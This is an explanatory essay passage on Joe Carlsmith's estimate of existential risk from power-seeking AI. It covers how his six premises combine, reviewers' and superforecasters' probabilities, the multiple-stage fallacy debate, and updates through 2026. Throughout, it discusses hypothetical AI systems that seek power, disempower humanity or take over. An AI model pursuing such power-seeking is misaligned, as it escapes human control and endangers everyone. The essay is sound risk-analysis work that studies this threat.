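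In another future, conscious AI systems replace humanity and flourish. If they are moral agents, Ord's definition counts them as part of "humanity", so humanity's potential may have survived. If they killed billions of people in the process, that would be one of the worst crimes imaginable, but might still not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Garfinkel raised a related case from *The Age of Em*, economist Robin Hanson's book about a world run by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith would tend to count the emulations as human.

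The click-maximizing AI systems in Carlsmith's reply to Aschenbrenner are unconscious. If they used everything within reach to get more clicks, nothing would be left that most people would recognize as good. This is the clearest catastrophe of the four cases, but it wouldn't count as one on the simplest reading of Ord's definition, because the systems could in theory stop and build something better. Premise 6 therefore needs a different definition.

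Finally, people might hand power to AI deliberately and with good information. Premise 5 doesn't cover this, so premise 6 doesn't apply, even if the resulting world is identical to the one with flourishing AI successors. Carlsmith admits that his definitions don't settle a case between a handover and a takeover, in which AI gains nearly all power through voluntary trades that benefit both sides at the time, but most people wouldn't have wanted the result if they had thought about it.

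### What the reviewers and forecasters thought

| Who | Probability of premise 6 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, May 2023 median | 40% |
| Aschenbrenner | 50% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 70% |
| Garfinkel | 75% |
| Superforecasters alone, September 2022 median | 76.5% |
| Tarsney | 80% |
| Levinstein | 90% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 95% |
| Lifland | 95% |
| Kokotajlo | 98% |
| Nanda | 98% |
| Thorstad | 98% |

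The anonymous computer scientist's answer was far below 0.1%, but this is the one Carlsmith suspected of resting on a misreading.

Optimism about the earlier premises didn't always carry over to this one. Thorstad thought permanent disempowerment wildly unlikely, but he was as sure as Kokotajlo that it would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's 50% is hard to interpret because he had already excluded most mild takeovers from his answer on premise 5. His argument about slightly wrong goals therefore can't lower his answer on premise 6 much without counting the same cases twice, so that answer depends mostly on his hope that AI will have better values than people.

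The superforecasters' medians are even less informative. When they answered alone, nine of the twenty-one gave premise 6 at least 95%, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four were in between. The low answers came mostly from the forecasters labeled AI experts. Some forecasters may not have answered the question as written. One gave premise 6 a 10% chance of being true if the first five premises are, but gave all six a 15% chance. Those answers are inconsistent, because the chance that all six are true can't exceed the chance that the sixth is true given the other five.

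Carlsmith said in 2023 that he was disinclined to defer to the superforecasters on this premise because it is largely a question of philosophy and ethics. He has a point, since they earned their reputation by predicting events, and no event will show whether a world of happy machines is worth as much as a world of happy people. Forecasting skill could still help with other parts of the premise, such as whether the AI systems would leave people alive or what they would do with their resources, although nobody has a track record on questions like these.

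The same argument is a reason to give Carlsmith's own number less weight, since he had thought little about the premise when he chose it. Philosophers would be more natural people to consult. Of the three who answered, Tarsney gave 80%, Levinstein 90% and Thorstad 98%. The group is tiny and hand-picked, but its estimates were much closer to Carlsmith's than to the superforecasters' final 40%.

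## How the probabilities combine, from about 5% to above 10%

Carlsmith's first four numbers multiply to 13.5% (65% × 80% × 40% × 65%), his 2021 probability that dangerous AI systems would be feasible, sought after and hard to make safe, and would then do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. His last two multiply to 38% (40% × 95%), the chance that such a situation would end in an existential catastrophe. Multiplying 13.5% by 38% gives 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%.

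Carlsmith thought 5% was slightly too low, because AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises was false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, bringing the total to 6% or 7%, though he called this adjustment especially unprincipled.

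Small differences on each premise compound into a large difference in the total. Six premises at 86% each give 40%, while six at 46% each give about 1%. That is roughly the range Carlsmith got when he combined high and low estimates for every premise. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He added that one might worry especially about the chance that the risk is much higher.

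An appendix to the report has a version with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. Carlsmith gives the second premise 35% instead of 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would be tempting enough to deploy. He also restated both versions using the probability that each step would *not* happen, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

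### Where the totals differ

The first two columns of figures below show products of each person's answers, and the last shows the overall probability they stated. Soares's products come from his quick answers to all six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and his stated total comes from his answers to the three-premise version.

| Who | Premises 1 to 4 | Premises 5 and 6 | Stated total |
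|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.49% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | no answer on premise 3 | far below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 1.8% | 22.5% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 medians | 10.4% | 2% | 1% |
| Wallace | 2.3% | no answer on premise 6 | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 3.6% | 63% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 8.8% | 40% | 3.5% |
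| Carlsmith, 2021 | 13.5% | 38% | 5% |
| Nanda | 14% | 63% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 25% | 45% | 12% |
| Lifland | 39% | 76% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 47% | 93% | 65% |
| Soares | 73% | 95% | above 77% |

The superforecasters nearly matched Carlsmith on the first four premises, but they gave the last two a combined probability of 2%, compared with his 38%. Their answers would have multiplied to 4% with his figure for the last two premises, and his to less than 0.3% with theirs. Almost all of their disagreement with him is therefore about what happens after the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4.

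However, their agreement with Carlsmith on the first four premises is partly a coincidence. Their answers to premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their 25% for premise 4 is less than half of his 65%, so the two differences almost cancel out.

Other low totals have different causes. Wallace's comes largely from his 10% for premise 1. Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith on premises 2 to 4, but his total was ten times lower because he expected APS systems to arrive later and was more hopeful about premises 5 and 6.

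Most of the reviewers' totals match the product of their answers, apart from rounding, presumably because they calculated them that way. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. Soares's six multiply to 69%, and he thought even 77% was too low. Both worried that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too small a result, and Soares also had in mind catastrophes that don't fit all the premises.

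The superforecasters' answers multiply to 0.2%, although their stated total was 1%. Part of this gap may come from using medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. Their individual totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, so the median total is 20%. The median for each premise is also 20%, so multiplying the medians gives 4%. A fivefold gap can appear even if every forecaster multiplies correctly and trusts the result.

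### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the error that worried Soares and Kokotajlo. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically sound, but the objection is that people are bad at estimating them. They don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and they hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the final estimate even if it adds no real obstacle.

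Soares points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step somewhere near 50%. Six such steps give about 1.5%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that the report's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". He thinks later steps should often get very high probabilities, because if the first few steps have already happened, something is probably driving events that will produce the remaining steps too. Soares suspected that he had made the same mistake, since his own total was lower with six premises than with three.

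Soares thought that reversing the argument doesn't help. In Carlsmith's reversed version, humanity survives if any one of six things goes right, so someone who gives each of them a 50% chance gets a 98% chance of survival. Soares wanted a list of things that must *all* go right. He suggested that humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival.

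Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that all three were necessary. People might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also argued that some predictions require many separate things to happen, such as lightning striking you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, and that you should then multiply their probabilities. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needed at least three claims that reasonable people could doubt separately: that advanced AI will arrive, that making it safe is hard, and that people will fail to cope. He agreed that a fast take-off or general incompetence could make several premises true together, but he saw little connection between how hard the technical problem is and how soon advanced AI arrives.

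The three-premise version is weak evidence against Soares's objection. Halving the number of steps didn't raise the total, but Carlsmith had deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an FTX Future Fund essay contest, contains better evidence. It reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who answered questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises and also estimated the overall risk directly. Their average answers to the separate questions multiplied to 19%, while their direct estimates averaged 23%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 30% and 39%. The direct estimates were higher, as Soares would expect, but the difference is far smaller than the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Some respondents may have deliberately kept their answers consistent,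 which would hide part of the effect.

Lifland made a related criticism of the framing. He compared the future of AI to a strategy board game, in which players try to reach a winning position as well as avoid losing. Humanity's winning position would be a stable state in which nobody was likely to deploy a catastrophic system. He argued that readers who think only about whether particular systems will cause a disaster may forget that every developer has to be stopped from causing one, and so give probabilities that are too low. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a truly good future would bring in too many other questions, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe.

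In 2025, Yudkowsky returned to the 5% in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a LessWrong post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He called it a multiple-stage-fallacy estimate that gave "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this misdescribed premise 2, which is about strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category than agentic AI. The commenter still agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy, because AI could take over without such incentives. Others argued about hindsight. One said that calling a past mistake obvious proves little unless somebody made a clear prediction at the time. Another said that people can still learn from mistakes they could not have recognized then.

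Raising Carlsmith's 80% to 100% would increase his total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. His much larger disagreement with Soares comes mainly from premises 3, 4 and 5, to which Soares gave at least 90% and Carlsmith between 40% and 65%.

### A lower estimate from a different average

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concludes that the multiplication makes the risk look too large, while most critics of the multiplication think it makes the risk look too small. Unlike Carlsmith's report, the paper assumes that someone has invented human-level AI and sets no 2070 deadline. Its method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilizations. A computer picks one survey answer at random for each question, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results are below 3%, and the geometric mean of all 5,000 (the 5,000th root of their product)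 is about 1.6%.

The totals cluster at the low end because a high answer can't offset a very low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% doesn't change the result. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a smaller chance that it is extremely high.

One reader objected that the geometric mean is the wrong average here. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%, but the geometric mean is about 10%. The essay also put a 7.6% chance on the risk being above 35%, which alone contributes at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the headline figure. The author replied that if a house's yearly risk of fire is 50% with one electrician's wiring and 1% with another's, the owner should find out who did the wiring instead of preparing for an average risk.

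That is good advice, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. An owner who doesn't know who did the wiring should still use the ordinary average to decide what insurance is worth. Another weakness of the simulation is that it combines answers from different people. Someone may give premise 5 a high probability because they assume earlier safeguards have already failed, and that link is lost when the simulation pairs their answer with someone else's.

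Thorstad doubts that anyone can yet estimate AI risk sensibly. If he is right, all these figures are too unreliable to guide policy.

### The revision of May 2022

When Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%, he added a note to the report saying that his probabilities had "shifted". The note gives no reason and no new numbers for the premises.

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he realized soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of being developed, so 5% overall implied that if they were developed, humanity would have about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more scared than those odds would suggest. He wrote that new evidence might have justified doubling his estimate, but that he might also simply have been wrong.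 The essay doesn't give revised premises either. Carlsmith had told Soares that he was thinking of revising premise 5, but neither the note nor the essay links this to the increase.

The essay also argues that someone whose estimate is 5% should see at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 10%. Otherwise their expected future estimate would exceed 5%, and they should raise their estimate now. Some increases are still predictable. Suppose a boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly. The passengers' risk of dying is 8%, but it will probably rise to 10% when the waterfall comes into view.

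If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's original numbers would give 7.9%. If the incentives to build them were also certain to be strong, the total would be 9.9%, so to get above 10% he must have raised a later premise or his allowance for other scenarios. Raising premise 6 to 100% and changing nothing else gives only 5.4%. Moderate increases in other premises would be enough. For example, putting premises 3 and 5 at 50% and premise 4 at 81%, with the rest unchanged, gives 10%.

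### The estimate in late 2026

The first two premises have become much more likely since 2021. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the best models could complete tasks of about one hour, mostly in software, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Later models have completed much longer tasks.

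Carlsmith's definition requires systems that outperform the *best* humans at some tasks that confer power, and METR's tasks don't measure strategic awareness. But he set the threshold low on purpose, and with more than forty years left until 2070, a 35% chance that premise 1 is false is no longer reasonable. Premise 2 is also close to certain, because companies already compete to build AI agents. One commenter in the 2025 LessWrong discussion had trouble imagining any definition of strong incentives that wasn't already met. The commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky still left about a 10% chance that some other kind of AI would be more useful by the time APS systems were feasible.

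Treating both premises as certain changes some reviewers' totals much more than others'. Wallace's total would be about 21%, before any reduction for premise 6, which he left blank. The superforecasters' total would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%, and Thorstad's would still be around 1 in 700,000, because they gave low probabilities to later premises.

The later probabilities might also change if APS systems arrive early. When Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40%, he noted that fifty years was a long time to make progress on safety, and researchers may now have much less time. But he also expected researchers to learn things from working with real systems that they couldn't learn in advance.

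A more recent survey produced much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting on existential risk polled the leaders and researchers who were due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%.

This question is broader than Carlsmith's. It allows thirty more years, includes extinction from any cause, and doesn't require AI to have sought power against its designers' intentions. It also doesn't require disempowerment to be a catastrophe, though some respondents said they had left out futures that preserved human values. The closest figure in Carlsmith's 2021 argument is the product of his first five premises, 5.4%. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people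 from using AI to seize power, so some may have been thinking of that possibility, which his premises exclude. People who work on existential risk have usually already decided that the danger is serious, so their median is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.
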